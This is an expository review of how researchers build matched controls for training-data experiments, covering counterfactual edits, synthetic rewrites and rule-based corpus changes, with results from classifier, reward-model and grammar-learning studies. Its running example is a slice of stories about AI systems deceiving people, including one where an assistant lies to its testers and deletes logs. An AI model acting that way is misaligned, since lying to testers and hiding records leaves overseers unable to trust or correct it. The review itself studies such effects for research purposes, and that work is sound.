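# Counterfactual and synthetic matched controls for training data interventions

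## What a control for a training data intervention must hold fixed

To find out what a set of documents teaches a language model, researchers train one model with the documents and another without them, then compare how the two behave. They have to replace the removed documents with other text, and their choice of text determines what the comparison measures. A matched control is replacement text that resembles the studied documents in length, style, topic and format but lacks the one property whose effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers can make one by altering the original documents (a counterfactual control) or by having a language model write new ones to the same specification (a synthetic control).

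An experimenter can intervene at any stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge and varied corpus, mostly of web pages. Fine-tuning comes near the end and adapts the model to a narrower job, such as answering questions, on a dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller. Many developers now add midtraining between the two. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, describe it as a phase that mixes more specialised text, such as code or mathematics, into the general data.

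### Two models and one slice

A training data intervention is the addition, removal or replacement of part of a model's training data to see how the trained model changes. The slice is the set of documents added, removed or replaced. An arm is one training condition, with its own data and resulting model. The basic experiment has two arms that differ in one slice and are otherwise as similar as the experimenter can make them.

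This does not always require training from scratch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. They pick test questions on which the model shows some behaviour, find the documents that seem relevant to those questions in the batch of data just before the behaviour appeared, change those documents, and train through the batch again. In one trial, they took facts that a model had just learned, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and replaced the documents that mention both names with unrelated ones. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentions either name eliminated the learning, but those documents made up 17.3 to 43.7% of the batch.

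Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the model had not got worse overall. But a document about France contains much more than the name of the capital, and the larger removal took all of that out too. More generally, Nadkarni and colleagues say that editing a few tokens tests a precise hypothesis but may have too small an effect to detect, while removing many documents changes word frequencies and subject matter along with what the experimenter meant to change.

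### Why the slice is a bundle

Suppose the slice is a few thousand stories in which AI systems deceive people, and the question is whether the claim that AIs deceive people makes a model trained on it behave worse. That claim is the target factor, the one property of the slice whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. The stories also have a topic (AI), a style, a typical length, a format and an author, which may be another language model. They also add tokens, which means more training. Comparing a model trained with the stories to one trained without them therefore measures the combined effect of all these properties.

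*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024), which studies how texts affect human readers, calls language "highly aliased", meaning that its properties correlate with one another. It separates the isolated effect of an attribute from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually comes along with the attribute. The natural effect is sometimes better to measure. *Text-Transport* (2023) prefers it for optimism because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and is hard to interpret without it. A developer who only has to decide whether to drop a set of documents from the training data could likewise use the natural effect. Someone who wants to know why the documents matter, or whether different documents with the same claim would matter too, needs the isolated effect.

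A single training data intervention can bundle several effects. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data. Each inserted document replaced existing text, so token counts stayed equal. Training once on a scientific paper raised the model's log-likelihood for that paper by 0.0232 nats (units of log-probability) per token more than for its held-out partner. But the held-out papers also gained 0.0421 nats per token, evidently because the model had learned something about papers in general, which made up most of the inserted text. Comparing the two models on an inserted paper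 therefore gives the sum of both effects, about 0.065, and only a little over a third of it comes from training on that particular paper.

### The average treatment effect for a training corpus

In statistics, a potential outcome is the result that would follow under a given treatment, whether or not anyone applied it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training data. The treatment is training on a text, the outcome is how well the model then predicts that text, and the effect is the difference between the outcome with the text in training and the outcome without it. A single training run shows only one of these outcomes for each text, so the paper estimates averages over many texts.

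For a slice, let Y(a, c, s) stand for the behaviour of the trained model, say its rate of misbehaviour. Here a is 1 if the slice has the target factor and 0 if it lacks it. The letter c covers everything else about the slice, from topic to token count, and s is the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights, the order of its data, or both. The average treatment effect of the target factor is then

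ATE = E[ Y(1, c, s) − Y(0, c, s) ]

where E means the average over c and s. What matters is that the same c stands in both terms. Comparing a model that had the slice with a model that had nothing in its place estimates something else:

E[ Y(1, c, s) ] − E[ Y(none, s) ]

The second term has no c in it at all, so everything c does to the model stays in the difference.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a text attribute in the same form for reward models, which grade another model's answers. In its example of a bad comparison, the texts with negative sentiment happen to have more typos than the positive ones. The difference between the two groups' average grades then includes the penalty for typos, so it can be large even when the grades do not depend on sentiment.

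Lin and colleagues allow averaging over the values of c found in all texts in a corpus, or only those found among texts with the attribute. A control that imitates one particular slice gives the narrower average, which statisticians call the effect on the treated and which measures what the target factor did in documents like these. Lin and colleagues' definition also requires overlap, meaning that for any given c, text with the attribute and text without it must both be possible. This requirement can fail, since a report on an AI that lied to its testers may have no honest counterpart with the same topic, events and tone.

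It also helps to ask about the effect of a factor rather than of whole texts. Wibisono and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that almost no exact text recurs, so the effect of one text compared with another is nearly impossible to estimate and would be of little use to know anyway.

Researchers can start two training runs from the same checkpoint, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient on both the drug and the placebo over the same period. However, a slice of text with a = 0 and an unchanged c usually does not exist, so somebody has to produce it.

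### What can take the place of a removed document

The simplest choice is a no-document baseline, an arm that receives neither the slice nor any control text. It controls for none of the things that change along with the slice, including the amount of training. Because this arm has fewer tokens, its run either ends sooner or repeats some of the remaining text.

Replacing the intervention data with ordinary text from the rest of the corpus holds the token count fixed. Liu and colleagues did this by continuing to train their control arm on general web text for as many tokens as the other arms used for code or mathematics, with all other training details the same. Compared with that control, a midtraining mix with 20% code cut a one-billion-parameter model's loss on a Python dataset from 2.174 to 1.888. This control is enough to test whether code data as a whole helps, which was their question.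 Experimenters who remove documents can likewise resample from what is left, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining* after filtering out text about AI. Neither method controls for topic, style, format or authorship, and resampling also means that the model sees some of the retained documents more than once.

A neutral rewrite paraphrases a document to remove the target factor and keep the remaining content. It holds the topic and much of the detail fixed, but it can introduce off-target changes, which are unintended differences such as corrected spelling or a calmer tone. It may also change the author. If people wrote the slice and a language model rewrote it, the two arms differ in who produced the text as well as in the claims it contains. A model that writes or rewrites the control text, the slice, or both is called the generator.

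To make a synthetic match, a generator writes a new document with the same topic, length and format but without the target factor. If the same generator wrote both the slice and the match, authorship is roughly equal, but the particular events and arguments differ because the new document doesn't follow the old one sentence by sentence. The generator may also write differently when prompted to write about deceitful AIs than about honest ones, perhaps with more drama or shorter sentences. If people wrote the slice, a synthetic match also introduces generator artifacts, which are properties that text has because a particular model wrote it and that may affect the model trained on it.

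### A ladder of controls

An experimenter who can run more than two arms can use several of these controls and measure the differences between arms. The table does this for the stories about deceptive AIs, assuming a generator wrote them. All its figures are invented.

| Added text | Misbehaviour (invented) | Rise over the row above | Reading of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 10% | | |
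| Unrelated human text | 11% | 1 point | Extra training |
| Unrelated generated text | 14% | 3 points | Generator |
| Neutral generated text on the same topic | 19% | 5 points | Topic |
| The slice | 24% | 5 points | Target factor |

Someone who trained only the top and bottom arms would conclude that stories of deceptive AIs raise misbehaviour by 14 points. Comparing all the arms attributes 5 of those points to the deception and another 5 to neutral text about AI. Each estimate depends on how well neighbouring rows are matched. For example, if the unrelated generated text is also longer than the unrelated human text, the 3-point difference between them reflects length as well as authorship.

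The readings also hold only if the effects are additive, so that the topic adds 5 points whatever else is true of the text. Suppose a further arm, with neutral human text on the same topic, came out at 12% (also an invented figure). The topic would then add 1 point in human text and 5 in generated text, while the generator would add 3 points off the topic and 7 on it. There would be no single correct way to divide the 8-point rise from 11% to 19% between topic and generator. The step from 19% to 24% would still isolate the target factor, because the two arms differ only in that factor. But it is the effect of deception in generated stories about AI, and the effect in newspaper articles by human reporters might be different.

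There is little evidence on whether such effects are additive. Reber and colleagues explicitly assume additivity in their method. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run, nearly all of them changes to the data, and found negligible interactions between them. But those experiments covered subjects as different as mathematics problems and leaked test answers, whereas a topic and a claim about it share the same sentences, so it would be unwise to rely on the result here.

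Variation between seeds limits every comparison of this kind. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, so a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. The amount of variation depends on the measure. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, two seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average. Accuracy scores can be far noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs that differed only in seed overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. They estimated that about 11 seeds per arm are needed for an effect of 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so at the same level of noise the 5-point steps in the table would take 17 or 18 seeds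 per arm, and the 1-point step more than 400.

Most of the practical work is producing the text for the row just above the slice. Experimenters may edit a few words of each document by hand or apply one rule, such as swapping pronouns, across a whole corpus. In fine-tuning, they can keep the prompts and change the answers. They can also use a generator to rewrite each document neutrally or to write matched documents from scratch.

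## Minimal edits that change the label and little else

The least intrusive way to make a control is to change a few words in each document of the slice. Researchers who train text classifiers also make such edits, but for a different purpose. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative can reach the right label for a bad reason. If most of the horror films in its training data got poor reviews, the word "horror" alone will make it more likely to label a review negative.

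Counterfactual data augmentation can break such links. Researchers take a labelled text, change as little as possible so that the opposite label becomes correct, and train on both versions. The word "horror" now appears in a negative review and in a nearly identical positive one, so the classifier has to tell them apart by the edited words. Each pair is in effect a document and its matched control, but the classifier trains on both, whereas in a training data intervention each arm gets only one.

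### Paying people to flip film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit IMDb film reviews. Each edited review had to deserve the opposite label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. One review complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Other edits were subtler, such as changing a description of the world of Atlantis in one film from fantastic to "supposed to be fantastic".

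The researchers excluded the longest fifth of the reviews, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They had two workers edit each review, read all the edits, and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They kept one edit per review, which left 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. An edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

They trained several classifiers on the results. The table gives the accuracy of two: a support vector machine (SVM), whose only input is how often each word occurs, and BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

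| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

After training on original reviews alone, the SVM did no better than chance on edited ones. It had given weight to words such as "romantic" (positive) and "horror" (negative), which the editors had no reason to change. The bottom two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same number of reviews. Replacing half the original reviews with edited ones lowered accuracy on original tests by less than 2 points and raised it on edited tests by 33 points for the SVM and 9 points for BERT.

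Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions. The results on text from other sources are better evidence. When trained on equal numbers of reviews, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews if its training set included edited reviews and 80.0% if it didn't. On Twitter posts, the scores were 82.9% with edited reviews and 79.3% without. Across five classifiers and three outside sources, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

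Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones, and it succeeded 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Positive and negative reviews were equally common in both groups, so BERT must have detected traces of the editing. These traces did little harm in their study because half the edits ran from positive to negative and half the other way, so the traces weren't associated with either label. In an experiment with original text in the treatment arm and edited text in the control arm, the traces would all be in the control arm.

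For the other check, the researchers deleted the words that the editors had changed and trained on what remained. The SVM and two other classifiers still predicted the original sentiment with 57.8 to 60.2% accuracy, although BERT did no better than chance. So the unedited text can still contain some information about the label, either as leftover opinion or as words like "horror" that tend to occur with it.

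### Swapping gendered words

An older form of the method changes the text but keeps the label. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop models from associating occupations with one gender. They copied each training text and swapped the gendered words in the copy, so that "he" became "she" and "actor" became "actress". Both texts had the same label, so a model trained on such pairs can learn that gender should not affect the label.

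One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured bias as the difference between a model's scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she", averaged over many occupations. In one model, adding the swapped copies cut this measure from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4 on a 100-point scale.

Swapping words by list is easy, but it causes mistakes. *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains two of them. A passage about Queen Elizabeth becomes one about a king still called Elizabeth, and "her" may need to become either "him" or "his". Lu and colleagues therefore made a version that uses grammatical tags to choose the right pronoun and leaves gendered words alone when they refer to somebody named in the text.

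They trained a small language model on each version. The crude swap reduced the model's bias by 85%, and the careful one by only 46%. Part of the gap comes from the test, which uses crude swaps. But the careful swap, though it produced more natural text, was also a less complete edit, because its exception for named people leaves many of the original links between gender and occupation in place.

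Blindly swapping gendered words can introduce faults that a grammar check misses. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "she gave birth", which becomes "he gave birth". The word list that Lu and colleagues used also pairs "governor" with "matron", so a sentence about a state governor changes in occupation and status as well as gender.

The problem gets worse in languages where other words must agree with the noun. Making the Spanish "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine means changing all three words, to "la ingeniera experta". In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) trained one Spanish language model on ordinary text and another with added naive swaps, which change the noun but not the words that agree with it. They then compared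 the log-likelihoods of several phrases, where a number closer to zero means a more probable phrase. The ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" rose from −32.2 in the first model to −27.1 in the second, making it more probable than both the correct masculine form (−27.8) and the correct feminine form (−31.6).

Their own method analyses the sentence, changes the noun's gender, infers which other words must change with it, and inflects those words. It produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, and reduced stereotyping across four languages by a factor of 2.5 on average. It can still turn "he is an engineer and a writer" into a sentence with a female engineer and a male writer, because two nouns joined by "and" need not share a gender in Spanish.

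### Edits against the same number of new examples

Adding edited copies also makes the training set bigger, and more data usually helps whatever it contains. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) separated the effect of the edits from the effect of size in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They worked on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for this task, four for each of about 1,700 original examples.

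Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three datasets: the 1,700 originals, the full set of 8,300 originals and edits, and 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source. They tested the resulting models on sentences from a much wider range of texts. The model trained on originals and edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary examples. Without that second comparison, the benefit of having more data would have been mistaken for a benefit of editing, and using a no-document baseline carries the same risk.

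The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set, because each edit repeats most of its original. One test adds "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. On this test, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained with ordinary examples, and worse even than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals.

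This result is in tension with the gains on Amazon and Twitter text, which also came from an equal-sized comparison. The two studies differ in task, model and test data, so both results may well be right. Kaushik and colleagues' figures for natural language inference already pointed to a trade-off. With 8,300 training examples in each case, BERT scored 73.5% on ordinary tests when the training set included edits and 77.8% when it did not. On edited tests, it scored 67.1% with edits in the training set and 55.4% without them.

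The lack of variety is not a drawback in a control, because text that is identical in both arms cannot explain a difference between them. The experimenter should worry more that the results may have been poor because the editors changed too few of the things that determine the label.

### Editing one relevant feature and leaving another

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue this with an example and a small mathematical model. In the example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a model trained on such pairs learns to rely on verbs. The editor could also have changed "two" to "three", but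 training on the verb edits doesn't teach the model to use numbers.

In the mathematical model, a text is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is either 1 or −1. Some of the numbers are robust features, whose relation to the label holds everywhere. The others are spurious features, whose relation to the label may change in new data. The robust features have mean yμᵣ, which is μᵣ for one label and −μᵣ for the other, and the spurious features have mean yμₛ.

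An edit adds a vector z, the edit vector, to the text and flips its label:

(x, y) → (x + z, −y)

The ideal edit moves the robust features by −2yμᵣ, from the average of one class to the average of the other, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. When a linear model trains on originals and ideal edits together, each spurious feature appears with the same value under both labels. It therefore carries no information about the label and gets a weight of zero, as intended.

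Now suppose the editor changes only some of the robust features. The unchanged ones also have the same value with both labels, so they get a weight of zero. Nothing in the data distinguishes a relevant feature the editor overlooked from an irrelevant one the editor was right to leave alone.

Proposition 1 in the paper shows that training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features carry too small a share of the relevant information. Error here means the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and an ideal model's, on new data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label.

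Take two robust features with averages of 0.6 and 0.8 and one spurious feature with an average of 1. All three vary around their averages with a variance of 1. The editor changes only the feature with the average of 0.6. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, then gives these weights:

| Model | Edited robust feature (0.6) | Unedited robust feature (0.8) | Spurious feature (1) | Error |
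|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained without edits | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Trained with incomplete edits | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |

The edits removed the spurious feature, but they also removed the more informative of the two robust features, and that loss outweighs the gain.

The general formula is short. Let a be the squared length of the average vector of the edited robust features, on a scale where all the robust features together come to 1. In the example a is 0.6², or 0.36. The error without edits is always 1/6, and the error with incomplete edits is

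(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The two are equal at a = 0.5. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, but their stated assumptions lead to 0.5. The example falls below both, so the argument holds with either figure.

Because real text is not a list of independent numbers, the authors also tested the idea on Kaushik and colleagues' inference data. They sorted the edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The model trained on insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on tests made by insertion, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary examples. But it reached only 67.8% on tests made by replacing single words, compared with 75.2%, and 55.0% on negation tests, compared with 69.3%. Accuracy on outside text rose when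 the authors mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

Some of their results fit this pattern less well. On a set of yes/no reading questions, training on single-word replacements did better than training on the ordinary examples on all five types of test. But the edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the model could still learn the other features from the ordinary ones.

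The editors also tended to add "not", a quick way to make one sentence contradict another, and this strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. On the test with the extra negation, accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% with ordinary examples. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding and shows that editors trying to remove one shortcut can strengthen another.

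### More varied edits

If the problem is that edits are too narrow, an obvious solution is to vary them. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) does this by borrowing words from other texts. For each film review, a search model searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews for ones on similar topics with the opposite sentiment. For a review that calls a sequel "opaque, self-indulgent and just plain boring", it might return a line about a delightful trailer. The language model GPT-3 then uses the borrowed words to edit the review, following the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers.

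The authors added 1,700 such edits to a set of IMDb reviews and tested the classifier on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.8%. It reached 88.2% with human edits and 88.4% with GPT-3 edits made without the borrowed words. Adding the same number of ordinary reviews instead lowered accuracy to 73.2%, but those reviews came from Amazon rather than IMDb, so the change of source may explain the drop.

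On inference, Dixit and colleagues compared their edits with the same number of new examples from another dataset for the same task. The edits did better on three of ten tests and worse on seven, never by more than 2.3 points. More variety seems to have made the edits about as good as ordinary data for this task.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) loosened the edit further in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They trained GPT-2 to write only positive or only negative sentences about films, gave it the opening of an original sentence, and forced it to use the same key nouns. In one rewrite, a player who couldn't wait to buy a game for the PS2 instead "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". Classifiers trained with these sentences scored 92.2% on Amazon reviews, against 90.4% for classifiers with no added examples. There was no comparison with classifiers given extra ordinary examples, so it is unclear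 how much of the gain came from the rewriting.

Howard and colleagues' tests of similarity are more useful here. When they dropped the rule about key nouns, so that GPT-2 wrote more freely, the classifiers did worse on every test set but one. When they kept the rule, training on sentences closer to the originals generally gave better results on outside test sets and on test sets made by editing. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies between a minimal edit and free writing. This conclusion is about training classifiers, and a control may need to stay closer to the original.

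Both methods produce more varied edits, but many of those edits have the wrong label. Kaushik and colleagues had discarded the few edits that failed to flip the sentiment, whereas Dixit and colleagues found wrong labels on about 40% of a sample of their edits. In a check of 50 sentences from one version of the GPT-2 method, only about half had changed sentiment as intended. The edits can also add new content. Given a sentence from a review of a *Wuthering Heights* film, GPT-2 produced one about the talents of the director Jean Renoir, whom the original does not mention.

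*People Make Better Edits* (2023) compared human and model-written edits for training detectors of harmful language and concluded that the human edits were better. The film-review results were more mixed, as human edits did best on tests that people had made by editing, but the CORE edits did better on SST-2. The models in these two studies are several generations old, and a current model would probably fail to flip the label much less often.

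### Model-written edits for reward models

More recent work applies the method to reward models, which learn to grade from pairs of answers. These models are prone to reward length or tidy formatting because better answers in the training data happen to have more of both. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses edited answers to address this.

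A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) first lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, with instructions to change little else. The reward model trains on the two versions, with the better one marked as preferred.

The authors accept that such a rewrite can change other things too. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the pair then still trains the reward model to score longer answers higher. So they add a second kind of pair that requires no rewriting. They attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so training on the tie corrects a reward model that still scores the longer one higher.

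On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the average accuracy of one nine-billion-parameter model from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. With another base model, Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary and difficult chat questions. None of these tests compared Crome with training on an equal number of new preference pairs from people, so the question that Huang and colleagues asked remains unanswered.

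Srivastava and colleagues trained one version of Crome on the quality edits alone and others with various kinds of tied pair added. Every version with tied pairs did better than the one without. This would be expected if a capable model, told to change one quality, regularly changes others too. They also tried paraphrases as tied pairs, and warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

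### What a small edit leaves in the control

Joshi and He's problem is that a classifier trained on both versions learns to ignore whatever the editor left unchanged. If the two versions go to separate arms, both models learn from the unchanged text, but the comparison can't measure its effect because that effect is the same in each arm.

Suppose the slice is stories about deceptive AI systems, and the editor changes "the assistant lied to its testers" to "the assistant reported to its testers". If the edited story still includes deleted logs and an engineer's growing suspicion, the control is still a story about deception. The experiment then measures the effect of stating the lie outright in stories that already imply it. That effect could be close to zero even if stories about deception have a large effect, and an experimenter who thought the edit was complete would wrongly conclude that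 such stories are harmless.

In a long document, an edit that flips the label is more likely to miss other passages that bear on it. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by about 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. Both workers had usually flipped the label, so a long review evidently has several places where an edit can flip it, and each worker left some of them unchanged.

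Edits that fail outright shrink the measured effect more predictably. If 40% of the control documents keep the target factor in full, and the effect is proportional to the number of documents that have it, then a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 2.8 times as many seeds, which is much more work than reading a sample of the edits first.

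Flipping a label also differs from removing a factor. Flipping a negative review gives a positive one, and the smallest edit to a story about a lying AI may well produce a story about an honest one. If stories about honest AIs improve a model's behaviour, the difference between models trained on the two versions includes that benefit as well as the harm from the stories about lying. To measure the harm alone, the experimenter needs a version in which honesty does not come up, which usually takes a larger edit.

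A more thorough edit removes more of the target factor but alters more of everything else. The CORE edits differed from their originals by an edit distance of 0.51, against 0.16 for the human edits. To address this, an experimenter can train several control arms, changing only the explicit statements in one and the supporting events as well in another. If misbehaviour falls further in the second, either the events matter or the heavier editing does. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can edit the slice just as heavily while keeping the deception in, or have a model rewrite each text twice so that both sides of the comparison show the effects of rewriting.

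## Rewriting a pretraining corpus by rule

A program can make the same edit wherever a pattern occurs in a corpus. The swaps of gendered words worked this way, and linguists now use the same approach to study how models learn grammar. They train one small model from scratch on an ordinary corpus and another on a copy in which a rule has deleted or altered a single construction. Since no language model has to write any of the control text, a generator's habits can't explain a difference between the two models.

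### Removing "a beautiful five days"

English speakers usually put a number before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, call the second pattern the AANN (article, adjective, numeral, noun). They wanted to know whether a model could learn it without seeing any examples. Using a search pattern based on part-of-speech tags, they found 2,448 AANNs in their 100-million-token corpus, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

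They trained models on four versions of the corpus, with three seeds for each. The first was the original, and the second lacked the AANNs. In the other two they kept the words of every AANN but put them in an order that English does not allow. "A whopping ninety pages" becomes "a ninety whopping pages" in one version (ANAN) and "ninety whopping a pages" in the other (NAAN).

Each test item has a correct AANN and four faulty versions, one with the adjective and numeral swapped and three that each lack a word. A model passes if it gives the correct phrase the highest score. Editing a corpus changes how often words occur in it, and the score has to allow for this. Misra and Mahowald used the syntactic log-odds ratio:

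SLOR(C) = (1 / |C|) × log [ p_m(C | prefix) / p_u(C) ]

C is the phrase and |C| is its length. p_m is the probability the model gives the phrase after the words that precede it, and p_u is the probability the phrase would have if each word's probability depended only on its frequency in the training corpus. Dividing by p_u keeps a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common.

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models trained on corpora with altered function words. It applies each rule used to alter the corpora to the test sentences, which come in pairs. If any rule makes the two sentences of a pair identical, it drops that pair for every model. It does not use perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, because the edits themselves make the text easier or harder to predict.

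Models trained on the original corpus passed about 70% of the AANN items. Removing the 2,448 AANNs from the corpus lowered this by about 23 points, to 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. The 47% is well above both that figure and the 20% expected from picking one of the five phrases at random, so the models learned much of the pattern from other text.

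The reordered corpora are closer to matched controls than the one with AANNs removed, because their sentences keep the original words, length and topic. Models trained on the NAAN corpus saw more than 2,000 examples of the invented NAAN order and none of the real AANN construction. They still learned the AANN better, passing about 43% of the AANN items and only 37% of the equivalent NAAN items.

But a scrambled phrase is also evidence for a rival word order, just as a story about an honest AI does more than leave out deception. This may be why the NAAN models scored 4 points lower on AANNs than the models that saw neither order, though with three seeds that gap could easily be chance. The ANAN corpus has a more specific problem, which is that its word order matches one of the four faulty versions in the AANN test, so its models were trained on a wrong answer.

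A rule can also miss examples. In a hand-checked sample, the search pattern found 17 of 18 AANNs. To test whether the missed ones could explain their result, Misra and Mahowald took the original corpus and changed 300 AANNs to one of the invented orders. The models scored almost the same as before, which suggests that models learn very little from 300 stray examples. The test isn't quite equivalent, though, because those 300 phrases competed with more than 2,100 correct AANNs, while any AANNs that the search missed would have had no such competition. The sample of 18 is also small enough to be compatible with a search that finds only 73% of AANNs, which would have left about 900 in the corpus.

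### Evidence that the rule does not match

If a model can learn AANNs from other text, deleting only the AANNs leaves some of their sources in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald tested some likely sources by deleting those as well. One was the use of plural measures as singular, as in "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". Deleting the 62,744 cases made unseen AANNs 36.5% less likely on average.

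They repeated other utterances to fill the gap, so every model saw the same number of tokens. As another control, they deleted as much text as in their largest deletion, but chose it at random from text that contained none of the suspected patterns. This did less harm, so the loss of data alone doesn't explain the result.

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) wrote rules to remove 15 grammatical constructions, one at a time, from a corpus of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Twelve of the rules relied on an automatic analysis of each sentence's grammar, and three looked for particular words. They trained language models on the filtered corpora and tested them on BLiMP, a standard set of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. Transformers trained on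 the full corpus chose the grammatical sentence 93.5% of the time for agreement between a determiner and its noun, and 72.9% of the time for verb agreement across a relative clause. Removing a construction generally had only a modest effect on the models' score for that construction.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused these rules to find out what the models were learning from instead. They applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a behaviour. Sentences matching a construction's rule made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

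They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not match the rule, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights with the rest of the data in the same order. In the control arm they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 constructions, by a median of about 12 points. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples.

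Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so some of the influential sentences may be examples that the rules missed. Other examples stayed in on purpose. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch" but not "this sketches"), the rule deletes only phrases whose noun appears in the test, so "those products" remains in the corpus. This is a good way to test whether models extend a pattern to new words, but anyone who assumed that the filtered corpus lacked the construction would badly underestimate how much the construction matters.

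### Putting one verb in another's place

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) examines verbs that resist the passive. "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. Learners might infer this from frequency, because they often see "last" in the active and almost never in the passive. They might also use meaning, because the passive suits verbs that describe doing something to the object, and a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour. These two cues occur together in real text, so Leong and Linzen edited the training data separately for each.

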